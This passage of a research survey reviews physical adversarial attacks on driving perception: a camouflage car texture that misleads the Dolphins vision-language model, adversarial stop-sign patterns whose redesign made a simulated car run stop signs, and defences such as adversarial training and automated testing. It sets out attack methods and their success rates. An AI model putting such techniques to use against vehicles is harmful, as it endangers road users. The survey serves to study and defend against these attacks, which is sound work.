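*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* uses a car texture to attack Dolphins, a driving model that outputs free text. Because there is no single class score to lower, the attack makes the features of a scene with the textured car as different as possible from those of the same scene with an ordinary car. It does this in the image encoder and in the layer that converts image features into input for the language model. The features in both are independent of the question, so one texture can affect the answers to many questions.

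In CARLA scenes, the texture succeeded in 78% of planning tests, 56% of prediction tests and 28% of perception tests, an average of 54%. The model seems to have given bad driving advice more often than it misdescribed what was in front of it. A random texture succeeded in no tests, and the RAUCA texture, designed to fool ordinary detectors, averaged 24%. The paper also reports success rates of 78% at 5 metres and 56% at 10 metres. Both exceed the 54% average, so they probably come from only part of the test.

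According to the abstract, the texture is effective on various models, but according to the conclusion, the attack works mainly with white-box access. The paper reports results only for Dolphins. These results are therefore good evidence that a language model doesn't protect a vision system from adversarial textures, but not that one texture can mislead many such systems.

A multimodal model can also fail without any special texture. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single photograph and searches for changes in an object's position and orientation that mislead vision-language models. The researchers reproduced the misleading poses with real objects, and these still misled the models against other backgrounds. This extends Alcorn and colleagues' work on strange poses to models that answer in words.

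### From a missed detection to a missed stop

A self-driving car bases its decisions on tracks, which link detections of the same object over time. A typical tracker starts a track after a few consecutive detections and deletes it only after a longer series of misses. For example, researchers have used a setting that requires 4 detections to start a track and 40 consecutive misses to delete it.

Suppose a camera takes 20 images per second and a pattern hides a stop sign in half of them. If the errors are independent, there is a 48% chance that one second of video contains the four detections in a row needed to start a track. The tracker would then drop the sign only after two seconds of uninterrupted misses, which is practically impossible at that rate. If the pattern hides the sign in 90% of images, the chance of starting a track in one second falls to less than 0.2%. A moderate drop in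 a pattern's success rate can therefore change whether a car almost never registers the sign or usually does.

Distance matters as well. A car travelling at speed $v$ that brakes at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 30 mph and 6 m/s², this is 15 metres. Hiding the sign at 8 metres does the attacker no good if the car has already started to brake at 20. Hiding it at 60 metres is pointless if the detector can't recognize any sign from that far away. Only the distances in between are useful to the attacker.

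In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested how much this changes the results of published attacks. They printed full-size stop signs with patterns from three earlier methods and filmed them along a car's path, from 45 metres away down to 4 metres. They measured how often four detectors found each sign, using at least 400 frames for each stretch of road. They then ran a driving simulator with a tracker, the planner from Baidu's Apollo and standard steering and speed control, randomly dropping detections to match the measured rates. The simulated car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs for each combination.

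None of the earlier patterns made the car run a stop sign, although their success rates per frame reached 71%. That figure overstates the pattern's effect because it is the average miss rate over all nine stretches of road, and YOLOv2 never detected an ordinary sign more than 20 metres away. Its average miss rate for the ordinary sign was 66%, so the pattern added only about 5 points.

### Designing for the critical distances

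Wang and colleagues then improved the attacks by changing the distribution of views in EOT. Earlier designers had sampled every image size of the sign equally often, but a camera on an approaching car records small sizes more often than large ones. If a sign is 20 pixels wide at 40 metres, it is 40 pixels wide at 20 metres and 80 at 10 metres. At constant speed, the car takes twice as long to get from 40 to 20 metres as from 20 to 10. The camera therefore takes twice as many images in which the sign is 20 to 40 pixels wide as images in which it is 40 to 80 pixels wide, although the second range contains twice as many sizes. In general, the probability of a size $s$ is proportional to $1/s^2$.

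They also limited the optimization to distances between the shortest braking distance and the furthest point at which the detector finds an ordinary sign. The table shows how often the car ran the stop sign. RP₂ and FTE are two of the earlier attacks:

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | Realistic sizes | Critical distances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
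| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

The 10% result also needed a smoothness penalty. The table leaves out speeds at which the system also ran ordinary stop signs. The system was easier to fool at higher speeds because it had to respond from further away, where the sign looks smaller.

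The paper's finding that earlier attacks had no effect on driving depends partly on how hard the simulated car brakes. When it braked at 3.4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², the original FTE pattern caused violations in 20% to 50% of runs at 35 mph, depending on the tracker. However, Wang and colleagues give no violation rate for an ordinary sign at the weaker braking rate. The car would need about 36 metres to stop, and YOLOv5 detected the ordinary sign in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 metres.

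The finding also doesn't extend to all adversarial patterns. In the same simulator, Xu and colleagues' T-shirt pattern, with its original optimization, led to collisions with the pedestrian in an average of 47% of runs. The new sampling raised this to 82%. This comparison also lacks a pedestrian in ordinary clothes. Wang and colleagues' claim that all earlier studies had tested only the detector is too broad, because Cao and colleagues reported in 2021 that Apollo hit their altered traffic cone in all 100 simulated runs.

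The cone also evaded the LiDAR, but a painted car or printed sign may still show up in a laser scan, so a system that compares its sensors could detect the attack. Wang and colleagues mention such a cross-check as a possible defence but didn't test it. They used white-box attacks and an open research system, and simulated errors as random and independent. Real errors tend to cluster, so long runs of detections and long runs of misses are both more likely than in their simulation.

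Research on vehicle textures has been slow to adopt such tests. *R-PGA* and the paper on driving language models both cite Wang and colleagues' study but measure only detections and answers. Robot studies are ahead, since some, such as Chen and colleagues' *Tex3D*, count failed tasks.

### Training on adversarial objects

A defender can use the same renderer to produce training images. Lyu and colleagues rendered 500 samples with their own texture, retrained the models on them and retested them from different camera positions. BEVFormer-base recovered from 19.1% to 61.5%, almost its original level. BEVFormer-small recovered from 28.5% to 47.9%, well below its original 72.1%, and BEVFormer-tiny gained only 3.5 points.

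One segmentation model did better on the adversarial car after retraining (61.4%) than it had on an ordinary car before (50.9%), so some of the improvement must come from extra training on simulated images. Retraining a control group on 500 images of ordinary cars would have shown how much. The results also omit the retrained models' performance on ordinary paint, so they don't show whether the defence reduces it.

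More importantly, the models were trained and tested on the same texture, so they may have learned to recognize that one pattern as a car. An attacker who knew about the retraining would optimize a new pattern against the retrained model, as Tu and colleagues did with their rooftop objects. Attacks using EOT defeated randomized defences, which showed how badly a defence can do when an attacker adapts to it.

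Similar caution applies to classifiers trained on flat adversarial images. The transferred images of Byun and colleagues had success rates of at most 8.7% against two such networks. But these images were designed on undefended source models, and an attacker could instead use a network with the same kind of training as the target.

Viewpoint-invariant adversarial training, which Shouwei Ruan, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, includes an adapting opponent in the training itself. It builds on ViewFool's search for bad viewpoints. With $W$ as the classifier's weights and $p_k$ as a distribution of viewpoints for object $k$, the training solves

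$$\min_W \sum_k \max_{p_k}\; \mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_k}\big[\ell\big(g_W(R_k(v)),\, y_k\big)\big] .$$

The inner step searches for viewpoints that the current classifier gets wrong, and the outer step trains the classifier on them. Each $p_k$ is a mixture of Gaussians because an object may have several separate regions of bad viewpoints. As the classifier improves, the old viewpoints stop being difficult, so the search has to continue. The method also shares viewpoint distributions between objects to help the classifier with new objects.

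This defence searches over camera positions and leaves the object's surface unchanged, so nothing in its formula prepares the classifier for the turtle's adversarial texture. It addresses the problem Alcorn and colleagues found, that training on 30 objects in strange poses hardly helped with new objects.

### Objects designed to be recognized

In *Unadversarial Examples* (2020), Hadi Salman, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues reversed the goal by optimizing patches and textures that make an object easier for a vision model to recognize. The only change this requires to the turtle's objective is replacing the wrong class $y'$ with the correct class $y$. Sampling fog, blur or poor light during the optimization should produce a pattern that helps in those conditions. The researchers tested the idea on standard image sets, in simulated robotics and with real objects. Ilyas and co-author Logan Engstrom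 had also worked on the turtle.

Transfer is a much smaller problem for someone designing helpful patterns than for an attacker. A warehouse operator that marks its shelves for its own robots has white-box access to the model and chooses the print, the lamps and the cameras. The pattern only has to work on that model, though a software update might require new prints. The method can't help with objects the operator doesn't own, such as other people's cars. It also doesn't defend against someone who covers the helpful pattern with a harmful one.

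### Automated testing

Developers can also look for weaknesses before they release a model. *RenderBender* mentions 3DB, a tool by Guillaume Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, as a way to find failures caused by small changes in pose. Users choose 3D objects and the properties to vary, such as pose, background or lighting, and 3DB renders the combinations realistically and records the model's answers. This needs no gradients, so it also works with a model that the tester can only query. However, the number of combinations grows quickly, and ten settings for each of six properties would require a million images.

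REVAMP, a Python library that Matthew Hull and colleagues presented in 2023, uses a differentiable renderer to optimize adversarial objects in scenes with realistic lighting, reflection and refraction. It can search thousands of texels at once, too many for a grid of settings to cover, but the tester needs the model's gradients. REVAMP therefore suits looking for a paint pattern on a truck that makes a model fail, while 3DB suits measuring how often the model fails as the truck turns. If either tool finds no failures, that result applies only to the objects and conditions tested.
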